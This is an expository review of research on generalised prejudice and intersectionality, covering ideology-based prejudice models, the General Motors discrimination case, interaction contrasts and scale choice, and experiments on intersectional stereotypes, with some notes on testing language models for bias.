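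Surveys that include both sorts of group support the second explanation. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys, conservatives felt colder than liberals towards gay people, feminists and environmentalists. Liberals felt colder than conservatives towards Christian fundamentalists, opponents of abortion and rich people. The usual link between conservatism and prejudice against Black people also reversed when researchers described the Black people as conservative.

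Brandt used the 2012 survey to build a formula that predicts how political ideology and prejudice will be associated for any given group:

b = 0.022 − 1.420 × t

Here t is how conservative the public thinks the group is, from −0.5 for the most liberal to 0.5 for the most conservative, and b is the expected difference in coldness between the most conservative and the most liberal respondents, as a fraction of the whole scale. For a group at −0.3, b is 0.022 + 0.426, or about 0.45, so the most conservative respondents should be about 45 points colder on a 100-point scale. For a group at 0.3, b is about −0.40, so the most liberal respondents should be about 40 points colder. For a group in the middle, the expected difference is only two points.

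The formula worked well in four other datasets, which included groups that Brandt had not used to build it. It consistently beat formulas based only on a group's status or on whether people choose to belong to the group. It failed most clearly for Muslims, whom Americans see as fairly conservative but whom conservatives tend to dislike. Brandt and Crawford suggest that conservatives may see Muslims as following a rival conservative tradition.

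Status predicted little in Brandt's formula, yet Bergh and his colleagues had found in 2016 that it mattered a great deal. Brandt's formula predicts the effect of a perceiver's politics, while the 2016 studies examined personality, so the two results address different questions. In *Mapping Principal Dimensions of Prejudice in the United States*, Bergh and Brandt (2021) found that both power and ideology mattered. They asked Americans about roughly 40 groups, taken from earlier research in which people had listed whatever groups came to mind, and again found three factors, but not the same three as in New Zealand.

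The broadest factor was prejudice against marginalised groups, such as Muslims, Black people and poor people. It also included Jews and Asians, although Americans stereotype both as successful. A second factor covered privileged and conservative groups, such as upper-class people and Republicans. A third set unconventional groups, such as atheists, against traditional ones. Bergh explains in his article for SPSP that people tend to like either Christians or atheists but rarely both. He also reports that empathic and open-minded people felt warmer towards marginalised groups but colder towards privileged and conservative ones. He says it is a separate question whether coldness towards Christians does as much harm as coldness towards Black people.

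Political rivalry doesn't explain all of this. Bergh and Brandt found that people who were prejudiced against marginalised and unconventional groups were less likely to donate to charity, even when the money would go to a conservative cause. In *Studying a Heterogeneous Array of Target Groups Can Help Us Understand Prejudice*, Brandt and Crawford report that people low in agreeableness are more prejudiced against both low-status and high-status groups. These people did not rate robots or frogs worse, so they weren't simply negative about everything.

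### How one factor becomes two opposed ones

In Crawford's first experiment, 333 Americans each rated either six left-wing or six right-wing activist groups. Traditionalism, the part of RWA that concerns traditional values, had a coefficient of 0.67 for prejudice against groups that threaten tradition, such as campaigners for gay rights, and −0.64 for prejudice against groups that defend it. SDO's coefficient also reversed, from 0.41 for opponents of social hierarchy to −0.23 for its supporters. With left-wing and right-wing groups pooled, neither scale correlated significantly with prejudice. Submission to authority, another part of RWA, predicted a willingness to deny political rights to activists on both sides, though not dislike of them.

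We can use the standard deviation of the scores to estimate roughly how prejudices against the two sides correlate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.27 in the first experiment, or about 0.23 after we remove the average difference between the two sides. In a second experiment, 252 people rated both sides, and their overall scores had a standard deviation of only 0.12. If the two prejudices were unrelated, averaging them would have given 0.23 / √2, or 0.16. The lower figure implies that people who were cold to one side tended to be warm to the other, with a correlation of about −0.45. The true correlation may be closer to zero, because the samples differed and people show weaker biases when they rate both sides.

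An invented example shows how negative correlations change a factor analysis. Suppose we measure coldness towards these four groups:

| | Immigrants | Gay people | Rich people | Christians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 1 | 0.45 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Gay people | 0.45 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Rich people | −0.30 | −0.30 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Christians | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 1 |

When all the correlations were 0.45, the best single score was the sum of the four ratings, each weighted by one half, and its variance was 2.35. The entries of the new matrix add up to 4 + 1.8 − 2.4 = 3.4, so the same score has a variance of 3.4/4 = 0.85, less than that of any single rating.

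A better score adds the ratings of immigrants and gay people and subtracts those of rich people and Christians. The subtraction turns the negative entries positive, so the variance is (4 + 1.8 + 2.4) / 4 = 2.05. This score is now the first component. A high score means coldness towards immigrants and gay people combined with warmth towards rich people and Christians, and a low score means the opposite.

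One common factor covers ratings of immigrants and gay people, and another covers ratings of rich people and Christians. Each rating has a loading of 0.67 on its own factor. The two factors correlate at −0.67, which gives the correlation of −0.30 between ratings from different pairs (0.67 × (−0.67) × 0.67). If that correlation had been zero, the two factors would have been independent.

The new first component accounts for 51% of the variance, compared with 59% when every correlation was positive. The signs of the loadings show the reversal, which a reader who looked only at the percentage could mistake for a slight weakening of generalised prejudice.

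Negative correlations are also evidence against the idea that generalised prejudice is only a habit of giving low ratings. Such a habit would lower ratings of both atheists and Christians, so it cannot explain why people who are colder towards atheists are warmer towards Christians. It would also hide some of the opposition between the two attitudes, which is therefore probably somewhat stronger than surveys suggest.

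In their 2022 synthesis, Bergh and Brandt discuss research that challenges two old ideas, that generalised prejudice is about "us" versus "them" and that it is a product of conservative ideology. They argue that researchers should study generalised prejudice at different levels of abstraction. The same person may have an attitude to lesbians, a broader attitude to marginalised groups and a still broader one to people in general. Evidence at one level needn't hold at another. A voter's racism may predict their sexism quite well but predict little about how they feel towards bankers.

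### Causes specific to one target

People like some groups more than others, even when the groups are similar. Cecil Meeusen, Fiona Kate Barlow and Sibley examined why in *Generalized and specific components of prejudice*, a study of New Zealanders. For prejudice, friendships and feelings of threat, they separated each person's average across several groups from how far their score for each group differed from that average. For example, someone might have many friends in one minority and none in another, or feel threatened by only one of them.

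Social dominance orientation (SDO) was the strongest predictor of people's average prejudice across groups. Threat, friendship and neighbourhood make-up mainly explained why people rated one group differently from another. Having more friends across all the groups had only a small effect on average prejudice. Bergh likewise thinks that simple contact is unlikely to cure sexism.

Social position can also affect one prejudice and not others. *Differentiated Threat and the Genesis of Prejudice*, by Meuleman, Abts and colleagues, compared attitudes to immigrants, Muslims, Jews and gay people. Attitudes to immigrants varied with social class, but attitudes to the other three groups did not. The researchers argue that relations between particular groups, and what political elites say about those groups, help to explain such differences.

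A general process can still underlie these specific attitudes. Brandt and Crawford found that seeing a group as a threat, or as holding different values, predicts dislike of many kinds of groups, among both liberals and conservatives. But people disagree about which groups are threatening, so two people who respond to threat in the same way will have opposite prejudices if one fears immigrants and the other fears evangelical Christians.

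### Choosing groups for tests of language models

Researchers who look for similar correlations in language models usually work with whole categories, such as race and religion. The human evidence doesn't support a single prediction for how racial and religious bias should correlate. Hostility to Muslims should correlate positively with hostility to Black people, but hostility to Christians could well correlate negatively with it. A religion score that averages hostility to both religious groups could show no correlation with racial bias, like the pooled ratings in Crawford's experiments.

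Correlations between prejudices can also vary greatly in size without changing sign. Among the Auckland students, attitudes towards two derogated groups correlated at about 0.5, while attitudes towards a derogated and a dangerous group would have correlated at only about 0.1. A researcher who finds a weak correlation between two biases in a set of models should therefore test other groups from the same categories before concluding that the biases are independent. The same check is useful when debiasing lowers one score and raises another, because people's attitudes towards the two groups may already be opposed.

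## Intersectionality and what counts as an interaction

Research on generalised prejudice compares one perceiver's attitudes to several groups, whereas intersectionality started from one person who belongs to two groups, and from courts that would treat that person as a member of only one group at a time. Crenshaw (1989) developed the idea in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, drawing on three American employment lawsuits.

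### The case against General Motors

Five Black women sued General Motors and their union over layoffs at a car plant in St. Louis. *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the decision on their appeal by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, gives the facts. Under the company's agreement with the union, the most recently hired workers lost their jobs first. In January 1974 the plant cut its workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. Before 1970 it had employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 more in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. All of these women except the janitor lost their jobs in the layoffs.

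The women who brought *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976) argued that the seniority rule prolonged the effects of the company's earlier refusal to hire Black women. In May 1976, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against them. The judge wrote that they could sue over race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". In the judge's view, a combined claim would be a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended, and accepting it would open a "Pandora's box" of new protected classes, one for every combination of categories.

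The claims looked weaker when examined separately. General Motors had employed women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the judge saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority rule to prolong. But those women worked in the department that made seats and upholstery, and none of them was Black. As Crenshaw points out, the employment of white women therefore hid the exclusion of Black women. An employer's race statistics can also hide it if they include Black men. The judge did not clear General Motors of race discrimination, but wanted to merge that claim with another case against the company. The plaintiffs in that case later won in part, but they had not challenged the seniority system.

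The appeal court did "not subscribe entirely" to the judge's reasoning, though it upheld part of the result on other grounds. Other courts accepted combined claims, one of them in 1980. Crenshaw also found no court that had rejected a white man's claim for combining race and sex, although white men who allege reverse discrimination usually rely on both. Such a man can't show that the employer rejects white people in general or men in general, because it hires white women and Black men.

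In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another of Crenshaw's cases, the court made nearly the opposite mistake. It treated a Black woman's complaint as too distinctive for her to represent women in general, which left her with statistics on Black women alone. There were so few Black women that promoting two more would have produced the expected number of Black women supervisors, and the court found no proof of discrimination. Anyone who divides data by several categories at once faces the same shortage of cases.

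Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a junction, where a car from any direction, or several cars together, can cause an accident. Black women may suffer discrimination much as white women do, much as Black men do, or through the combined effects of both, which Crenshaw calls double discrimination. Sometimes they suffer it specifically as Black women, in a way that is not the sum of racism and sexism. Crenshaw writes that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and ...", but her account also includes harms that add up.

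### The interaction contrast

Suppose an employer rates otherwise identical candidates from 0 to 100. A white man gets 80, a white woman 70 and a Black man 65, so the penalties are 10 points for gender and 15 for race. The additive prediction for a Black woman is 80 − 10 − 15 = 55. The interaction contrast measures the departure from it:

interaction = both − first alone − second alone + neither

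For a Black woman with a rating of x, this is x − 70 − 65 + 80, or x − 55. Rival theories predict different values of x:

| Prediction | Black woman's rating | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Double jeopardy, in which the penalties add up | 55 | 0 |
| More than the sum | 45 | −10 |
| Less than the sum | 60 | +5 |
| Race dominates and gender is ignored | 65 | +10 |
| Gender dominates and race is ignored | 70 | +15 |

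"Double jeopardy" is an older phrase for the position of Black women. In *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) interpret it as additive effects and contrast it with the sociologist Deborah King's "multiple jeopardy", which also requires an interaction. Additive effects alone would make a Black woman do worse than both a white woman and a Black man, so doing worse than both is not enough to show an interaction. The signs in the table would flip if we counted points deducted instead of points awarded.

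Emergent content concerns a trait, so it needs a different measure, such as the percentage of people who ascribe the trait to each group. If this is 2% for white men, 3% for white women, 3% for Black men and 40% for Black women, the interaction is 40 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 36 percentage points.

Different psychological processes can produce the same contrast. *Stereotyping, prejudice, and discrimination at the intersection of race and gender* (Hudson, Myer and Berney, 2024) reviews several theories. In the lens-based account, perceivers attend mainly to one category at a time, and the context affects which one. An employer who attends only to gender would give the Black woman 70. According to the theory of gendered prejudice, racial hostility falls mainly on men, while women suffer mostly from sexism. In its simplest form, this theory also predicts 70. A researcher could tell the two apart by making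 race more relevant to the situation, because the lens-based account predicts that the rating would then move towards 65.

An average can also fail to match any individual case. If half of the employers consider only race and give 65, while the other half consider only gender and give 70, the mean is 67.5 and the interaction is +12.5, although no employer has an interaction of that size.

The contrast also does not identify which group gets special treatment. Suppose the white man gets 80 and everyone else gets 50. The employer is more simply described as favouring white men and treating everyone else alike than as being lenient towards Black women, but the interaction may suggest leniency. It is 50 − 50 − 50 + 80 = +30, which means that the Black woman's penalty is less than the sum of the separate penalties for race and gender.

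Some researchers define an interaction relative to the average of all groups instead of relative to white men. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), a study of bias in language models, uses this baseline. With ratings of 80, 70, 65 and 45, the mean is 57.5 for women, 55 for Black candidates and 65 overall. The prediction for a Black woman is 57.5 + 55 − 65 = 47.5, and the interaction is −2.5. The contrast from the table is −10 for the same ratings. With two categories of two equally large groups each, the interaction based on averages is always a quarter of that contrast, so readers can't compare interaction sizes across studies without checking the baseline.

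In a regression, the contrast is the coefficient c in this equation:

rating = 80 − 10 × woman + (−15) × Black + c × woman × Black

"Woman" and "Black" are each 1 or 0, so their product is 1 only for a Black woman. Many social scientists call c a multiplicative effect because of this product. *Understanding unequal ageing*, for example, uses the word this way for linear models. But the equation still adds and subtracts points, and epidemiologists use "multiplicative" for a comparison of ratios.

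### Why the verdict depends on the scale

If employers call back 20% of white men, 10% of white women, 10% of Black men and 5% of Black women, the interaction is 5 − 10 − 10 + 20 = 5 percentage points. But there is no interaction in ratios, because being a woman halves the callback rate among both white and Black applicants.

| Comparison | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in callback rates | 5 − 10 − 10 + 20 | +5 points |
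| Ratios of callback rates | (5 × 20) / (10 × 10) | None (1.00) |
| Ratios of rejection rates | (95 × 80) / (90 × 90) | Fewer rejections than predicted (0.94) |
| Ratios of odds | (5/95 × 20/80) / (10/90 × 10/90) | More callbacks than predicted (1.07) |

The odds of a callback are the number of callbacks divided by the number of rejections. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, works with these odds. When researchers compare ratios, counting rejections instead of callbacks gives a different answer from the same decisions.

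This disagreement is not peculiar to these numbers. Call the rate for applicants in neither disadvantaged group n, and the rates for those in only one of them a and b. The additive prediction for the combined group is a + b − n, and the ratio prediction is a × b / n. The gap between the two is:

(a × b / n) − (a + b − n) = (a − n) × (b − n) / n

In the example, the gap between the additive and ratio predictions is (−10) × (−10) / 20 = 5 points. The gap is zero only if race or gender makes no difference by itself, so whenever both matter, a result with no interaction on one scale has an interaction on the other. The interaction can also have opposite signs on the two scales. A callback rate of 4% for Black women would be above the additive prediction of 0% but below the ratio prediction of 5%.

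Differences in callback rates are useful for measuring how many people a disadvantage affects. Per 1,000 applicants, white women get 100 fewer callbacks than white men, and Black women get 50 fewer than Black men. *Associations of perceived neighborhood factors and Alzheimer’s disease polygenic score with cognition* explains that epidemiologists often favour the additive scale for public health for this reason. But differences can make discrimination against the worst-off group look mild because that group's callback rate has little room to fall. Here the additive prediction for Black women is 0%, so they could not do worse than predicted even if nobody called any of them back.

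Ratios suit a process in which each disadvantage removes a share of the remaining candidates. If one reviewer discarded half of all applications from women, and another discarded half of all applications from Black people, together they would produce the callback rates above without either treating Black women specially. The rates don't prove this happened, since one reviewer with a separate rule for each group could produce them too. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of guidelines for medical research, likewise cautions that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism.

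When both questions matter, researchers can report both scales. *When social identities intersect* reports both for the growth of Hindu and Muslim children in India, where some families also belong to disadvantaged castes or tribes. In its terms, the joint disparity is the gap between the doubly disadvantaged group and the most advantaged one, and the referent disparities are the gaps for each disadvantage alone. Subtracting the referent disparities from the joint disparity gives the excess intersectional disparity. In the callback example, this is 15 − 10 − 10 = −5 points.

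Ratings raise a further problem, because nobody knows whether the step from 80 to 70 means as much to a perceiver as the step from 65 to 55. Stretching one end of the scale can create or remove an interaction, unless the interaction reverses which group scores higher. In the first section's hiring model, which passed separate tests for gender and race, being a woman helped white applicants and harmed Black ones. No rescaling that keeps higher rates above lower ones can remove that reversal.

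### What people value and what they believe

Social categories can interact in what perceivers believe about a target without interacting in how much they value the target. For example, the stereotype that links hair weaves with African American women is an interaction in belief. Someone who holds it might still rate these women exactly as an additive model predicts, because the trait need not affect how much that person values them.

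A stereotype can also change at an intersection without any interaction. Hudson and colleagues describe a theory called MOSAIC, which starts from an American association between Black people and masculinity. It predicts that this association dilutes the stereotype of women when applied to Black women and amplifies the stereotype of men when applied to Black men. Suppose people rate the masculinity of white men at 70, white women at 30, Black men at 80 and Black women at 40. Both predictions hold, yet the interaction is 40 − 30 − 80 + 70 = 0. Whether the association helps or harms a Black woman depends on what the perceiver wants. The theory predicts that perceivers will punish her less than a white woman for acting dominantly, because they hold her less strictly to the rule that women should be deferential.

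Additive opinions can produce an interaction in decisions. With the double jeopardy ratings of 80, 70, 65 and 55, an employer who hires everyone rated above 60 would hire the white man, the white woman and the Black man, but not the Black woman. Although the ratings have no interaction, the hiring decisions have the largest one that could harm her in this setting, with a contrast of 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Rahul and colleagues met a similar problem with questionnaire answers, where rounding to the nearest point on the scale was enough to create interactions.

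A cutoff can also make a stereotype look emergent. Suppose researchers list only traits that at least 15% of respondents name for a group. If nobody names a trait for white men, 10% name it for white women, 10% for Black men and 20% for Black women, the trait appears only on the list for Black women. But the percentages are exactly additive, so researchers need them as well as the lists.

### Whether a statistical interaction can capture intersectionality

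An interaction contrast compares groups that a researcher has already defined. The political scientist Ange-Marie Hancock, in *When Multiplication Doesn’t Equal Quick Addition* (2007), objects that adding an interaction term to a regression doesn't change how researchers understand those groups. Researchers still treat race and gender as fixed and independent categories, and "Black women" as a uniform group. She thinks intersectional research should treat the relationship between categories as an open question, allow for differences within each group, and study individuals together with the institutions around them.

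Hancock's main example is Derrick Bell's book on American schools, *Silent Covenants*. Bell proposes independent African American schools as a remedy for inner-city education, but of the 96 counties with African American majorities in the 2000 census, 95 were in the South and only two counted as urban. He also draws on separate research about race and about gender to suggest pregnancy prevention for Black girls and violence prevention for Black boys. According to Hancock, this overlooks rising violence among girls and would leave nobody responsible for them. A more elaborate regression would not help if nobody had collected data on the problem.

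She still proposes a numerical method, fuzzy sets, in which a person can belong to a group to a degree between 0 and 1. A graduate student, for example, may have a low income but be highly educated and have good prospects, so a researcher might count the student as a partial member of the working poor. This describes people more accurately than a yes-or-no category, though someone still has to decide how much income, education and prospects should count.

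Hudson and colleagues raise a broader objection, warning that psychologists who treat intersectionality only as a statistical interaction overlook historical and current power and the emergent properties of combined identities. General Motors, for example, chose which workers to lay off by date of hire, so a regression that controlled for that date could show no effect of race or gender and no interaction between them. It would miss the earlier hiring practices that had given nearly every Black woman a late hire date. Leaving the date out would reveal the disparity, but the coefficient still wouldn't show how the seniority rule and the earlier exclusion had produced it.

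Evans and colleagues, who use statistics themselves, accept much of this. They distinguish intersectional experiences, such as discrimination aimed specifically at Black women, from the effects of those experiences on an outcome such as health. An experience can be real without producing a significant interaction in the measured outcome. They conclude that a missing interaction neither proves nor disproves intersectionality, which they regard more as a framework for asking questions than as a testable theory. *Understanding unequal ageing* adds that large health differences between intersectional groups are often mostly due to additive effects. A study that looked only for interactions would miss most of that inequality.

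If a missing interaction can't count against intersectionality, finding one can't be strong evidence for it either. Narrower claims can still be tested. For example, data could refute the claim that employers in a particular city call back fewer Black women than the ratio prediction implies, whatever one thinks of the wider framework.

Quantitative researchers also have an answer to the complaint that they treat groups as uniform. MAIHDA, the method that Evans and colleagues teach, sorts people into many combined groups and measures how much they differ within groups as well as between them. Their simulated example sorts 33,000 people into 384 groups by sex, race, education, income and age, and the outcome is a measure of blood sugar. Some groups have fewer than ten members, so a few unusual people could distort a group's average. The method therefore pulls unreliable averages towards the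 model's predictions. The observed averages run from 23.5 to 53.8, but the model's estimates run only from 34.2 to 48.1. This makes chance extremes less misleading, though it can also hide a real extreme in a very small group.

An interaction does not measure injustice. Rahul and colleagues call their additive test "a working definition rather than the theory's own", and say that it measures interactions in what language models attribute to people, not harm. A model that deducted 10 points for being a woman and 15 for being Black would show no interaction but would still rate Black women lowest.

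## How people judge those who belong to two groups at once

Psychologists have tested the additive prediction by asking people to list traits, rate managers and job applicants, or sort faces as fast as they can. Adding the separate effects often predicts overall liking closely, but it predicts stereotypes less well. One well-known exception was the finding that Black women could act dominantly at work without being penalised, but it disappeared when researchers repeated the experiment with far more people.

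### Traits that appear and traits that vanish

Ghavami and Peplau (2013) asked American undergraduates to list attributes of groups defined by ethnicity, by gender or by both. According to *Sexism and Stereotypes*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, the students described Black women as loud, confident and overweight, and as having an attitude. They also listed "loud" for Black people in general, but their other words for that group were mostly different, such as "athletic" and "criminals". Machine learning researchers later used the students' lists to test embeddings.

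The lists for Black people and Black men shared 12 of their 15 most frequent traits, while those for Black people and Black women shared only five. Up to ten of the 15 traits for Black women could therefore be emergent, but the number is lower if some of them also appeared on the list for women in general. Students described Middle Eastern women as quiet, family-oriented and housewives. Nobody used these words for Middle Eastern people or Middle Eastern men, but they may also come from the stereotype of women in general.

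When students described women without mentioning ethnicity, their answers were closest to those for white women. An additive prediction for Black women that starts from the stereotype of "women" therefore already includes much of the stereotype of white women.

In 2019, Gans, Bergstrom and colleagues asked American online workers for up to five words that most people associate with various groups of women (*Intersectional stereotypes*, 2026). The final sample had 426 people, with 82 to 89 describing each group. The table shows how often they mentioned some of the traits.

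| Trait and combined group | Women of that race | Old women | Old women of that race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious, old Black women | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Cheap, old white women | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Discriminated against, old Arab women | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Slow, old white women | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Slow, old Black women | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| Slow, old Arab women | 0 | 19 | 0 |

The additive prediction is the sum of the first two numbers minus the mentions for women in general. For "religious" it can't exceed 5, so the 18 mentions for old Black women are well above it. For "slow", the prediction for old Black women is close to 20 unless many people described women in general as slow, but there were only two mentions. "Frail" and "forgetful" disappeared in much the same way for old Black and old Arab women. A researcher who looked only for emergent traits would miss these departures, although they are just as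 large.

In 34 of 70 trait comparisons, the combined group resembled one of its constituent groups and differed from the other. In 25 the groups did not clearly differ, and in five the combined group fell in between. Gans and colleagues count five traits as unique to a combination. Their data contain a sixth, "old-fashioned", which was mentioned 19 times for old Arab women, 4 times for Arab women and 7 times for old women.

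Gans and colleagues think the rarer of two categories has more influence on the stereotype. About 58% of Americans are white, 17% are older adults, 12% are Black and less than 1% are Arab. As they would expect, the stereotype of old white women overlapped more with that of old women (69%) than with that of white women (41%). For old Black women, the two overlaps were nearly equal, at 54% and 56%. The stereotype of old Arab women overlapped more with that of Arab women (63%) than with that of old women (55%), but a gap of eight points is weak support. Participants reported what "most people" think, so the study measured their knowledge of stereotypes, not whether they believed them.

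### How race affects the perception of gender

One category can also change how people perceive another. Many Americans associate Black people with masculinity and Asian people with femininity. Axt, Atwood and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Asian Men and Black Women Hold Weaker Race–Gender Associations* by recording the mouse movements of 1,071 Americans as they sorted Black and East Asian faces as male or female. In earlier work with this method, people usually chose the correct answer, but as they moved the mouse to "Women", it strayed further towards "Men" for Black women's faces than for Asian women's.

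Axt and colleagues measured how far the mouse strayed, how irregular its path was and how long participants took to answer. They tested four such measures in each of four groups of participants, and race and gender interacted in 14 of the 16 tests. The interaction in response time ranged from 19 milliseconds among Black participants, which was not significant, to 35 milliseconds among East Asian participants. These delays are tiny, and taking longer to recognise a Black woman as a woman does not necessarily mean thinking less of her.

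Black women showed weaker associations than Black men on all four measures, and Asian men weaker than Asian women on three. A second study found the same pattern among East Asian people in the United States and in China. The researchers suggest that people absorb a stereotype less if it contradicts their view of themselves. Contact with one's own racial group can't easily explain the result, because Black men and Black women both have plenty of it. But the researchers had planned to compare only racial groups, which hardly differed, and added the comparison by gender later.

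The association also depended on the task. Participants reported it when asked directly, but it did not appear in a priming task, in which they sorted words as male or female and a face flashed up before each word. *Perceptual Calibration in Intersectional Race and Gender Categorization Across Development* proposes that children may be slower to sort Black women's faces because they learn what a woman's face looks like from the faces they see most often, so the slower sorting need not come from beliefs.

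### Two stigmas that seem to offset each other

In 2012 Livingston, Rosette and Washington reported in *Can an Agentic Black Woman Get Ahead?* that dominant behaviour lowered the status participants gave to leaders who were white women or Black men, but not to those who were Black women or white men. Participants read about a senior vice president who reprimanded an employee and either demanded better performance (the dominant version) or encouraged it.

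The experiment had 84 participants in eight conditions, or about ten in each. To compare the penalty for dominance between Black and white women, we need four averages, and the standard error of that comparison is:

standard error = 2 × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the ratings and n is the number of people per condition. With n at 10.5, the standard error is about 0.62 standard deviations, so the difference had to exceed roughly 1.2 standard deviations to be significant. Very few effects in social psychology are that large. The standard error is also twice that of a simple comparison between dominant and supportive women, so measuring the interaction as precisely takes four times as many people.

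*Registered Report* (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,996 adults. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect their data, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. If the participants were spread evenly over eight conditions, the sample was large enough to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Black women, white women and men all lost status when they acted dominantly. FORRT's *Can an Agentic Black Woman Get Ahead?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists an earlier failed replication by students. Other studies cited by *Registered Report* had already conflicted: one found the worst backlash against dominant Black women when they were politicians, and another found that race made no difference to the backlash against women who expressed anger. The 2012 result is no longer good evidence that race and gender offset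 each other.

A second experiment from 2012, Rosette and Livingston's *Failure is not an option for Black women*, varied whether a leader's organisation succeeded or failed. When it succeeded, participants rated Black women, Black men and white women about equally, and all of them below white men, so Black women faced no added penalty for belonging to both groups. When it failed, participants penalised Black women disproportionately. Averaging the two conditions could have made the penalties for race and gender look additive.

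Pedulla (2014) examined race and sexual orientation in a survey experiment with job applications. Pedulla reasoned that a stereotype of gay men as weak might counteract a stereotype of Black men as threatening, so that being gay would harm white applicants and help Black ones. The recommended salaries fitted this prediction. If the effect of being gay really does reverse with race, no change of scale can remove that reversal. Wilson et al. (2017) studied how people judge the leadership of gay and straight Black and white men, and likewise argue that perceptions of combined identities usually do not follow simply from perceptions of each identity. But after the failure of the dominance experiment, Pedulla's result also needs a large replication before anyone relies on it.

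### When one category outweighs the others

The largest set of experiments in this area found almost no interactions. *Intersectional Implicit Bias* (Connor, Weeks and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 5,204 participants, who were mostly students in the first three. The researchers used a variant of the Implicit Association Test in which all the photographs of people share a key with good words in one round and with bad words in the other. They scored each photograph separately by comparing response times across the whole sample.

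In the later studies, the researchers used photo-editing software to combine 24 faces and 24 bodies into images of 144 people. The same face could appear above a shabby shirt or a smart one, and the same clothes could appear on an Asian, Black or white person. This separated race from class, but not class from attractiveness, because other people rated the upper-class bodies as much more attractive than the lower-class ones, at 54 out of 100 compared with 31.

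In the fourth study, a sample of 1,620 adults matched the American population in gender, age and race. The scores below are expressed in standard deviations of response time, for a person of average class and age:

| | Black | White | Effect of being white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −0.119 | −0.065 | +0.054 |
| Woman | +0.025 | +0.079 | +0.054 |
| Effect of being a woman | +0.144 | +0.144 | |

These values come from a model without interactions, and adding interactions did not significantly improve it. Gender mattered nearly three times as much as race. A person one standard deviation above another in class scored 0.032 points higher, and age made no significant difference. Asian people scored about the same as white people. Connor and colleagues call this pattern asymmetrically compounding bias, because the biases add up but one is much larger than the rest.

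Black women scored higher than white men in this test. The usual form of double jeopardy assumes that racial and gender bias both count against a Black woman, but here the gender bias favoured women. Even if the two biases are additive, we therefore can't predict which group will score lowest without knowing the direction of each, which can change with the situation. A quick positive association with women does not mean that employers prefer to promote them.

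An earlier study in the series did find an interaction. Among 371 students, class mattered a great deal for photographs of women and hardly at all for those of men, so upper-class women scored especially well. The effect was large, but it disappeared in the next study, which had more participants and better-matched photographs. Connor and colleagues might still have missed small interactions, because that second study had a good chance of detecting only those that accounted for roughly 5 to 15% of the variation among photographs.

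The dominance of gender also depended on the test. The same 371 students showed no clear preference for white over Black people when they sorted photographs in this way, but they showed a substantial preference in the ordinary race version, where the keys are labelled "White American" and "Black American". In a third task, participants judged words after seeing a photograph for a fifth of a second. Gender then accounted for about 9% of the variation among photographs and class for about 7%, compared with 43% and 13% in the sorting task. This task was very noisy, so the true weights are hard to judge, but gender clearly no longer dominated.

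### Black women and first impressions of competence

Sometimes race and gender each have a positive effect on ratings, but their combined effect is smaller than the sum of the two. In *Intersectional Bias in First Impressions of Competence*, a preprint, participants rated white women and Black men as more competent than white men, but this advantage was weaker for Black women. For example, if white men averaged 50 and both white women and Black men averaged 55, the additive prediction for Black women would be 60. If Black women averaged 52, the interaction would be −8, even though their rating was higher than white men's.

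The preprint has two versions, and it is unclear which is current. One has seven studies, 884 participants and the higher version number. The other has five studies and 582 participants, but entered a preprint index later, in May 2026. Both report the same main pattern and reject a simple sum, but emphasise different explanations.

The longer version is about self-control. People who personally wanted to be unprejudiced gave higher ratings to minority targets, but still rated Black women below Black men and white women. Participants also completed the Stroop task, which requires ignoring the meaning of a word, and better performance predicted higher ratings only for Black women. In the shorter version, *Intersectional Bias in First Impressions of Competence* examines the comparisons participants could make. When the design drew less attention to comparisons across race and gender, ratings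 of Black women partly recovered, but Black women still gained no detectable advantage from being Black.

*Effortful Bias Regulation in Social Evaluations*, a related preprint with 298 participants, found the same missing advantage. It modelled quick decisions as evidence building up to a threshold. Participants accumulated evidence of competence more slowly for Black women, but did not start out leaning against them or require more evidence. Internal motivation to be unprejudiced reduced the disadvantage, while pressure from others increased it. The results for self-control were mixed, so the explanation in the longer version is uncertain.

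All of these studies leave open whether the participants believed that white men were less competent. They may have raised their ratings of Black men and white women to avoid seeming prejudiced. If so, the interaction would reflect which groups people remember to correct for rather than a stereotype about Black women's abilities.

### Three explanations

Purdie-Vaughns and Eibach (2008) proposed that people may overlook someone who belongs to two groups but isn't seen as typical of either, which they called intersectional invisibility. People tend to picture a man when they think of a typical Black person and a white woman when they think of a typical woman, so a Black woman fits neither picture well. Being overlooked can spare her some of the hostility aimed at Black men, but it can also deprive her of attention and recognition.

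If the stereotypes of two groups apply less strongly to someone who belongs to both, people should judge that person more favourably than an additive model predicts when both stereotypes are harmful, and less favourably when both are helpful. The competence ratings fit the second case. The small overlap between the trait lists for Black people and Black women also fits the theory. *Marginalizing Black Gay Men in Anti-Racism and Anti-Homophobia Leadership* (2026) extends the idea to Black gay men, with the hypothesis that anti-racism and anti-homophobia campaign groups both overlook them as leaders and prefer Black heterosexual men or other candidates.

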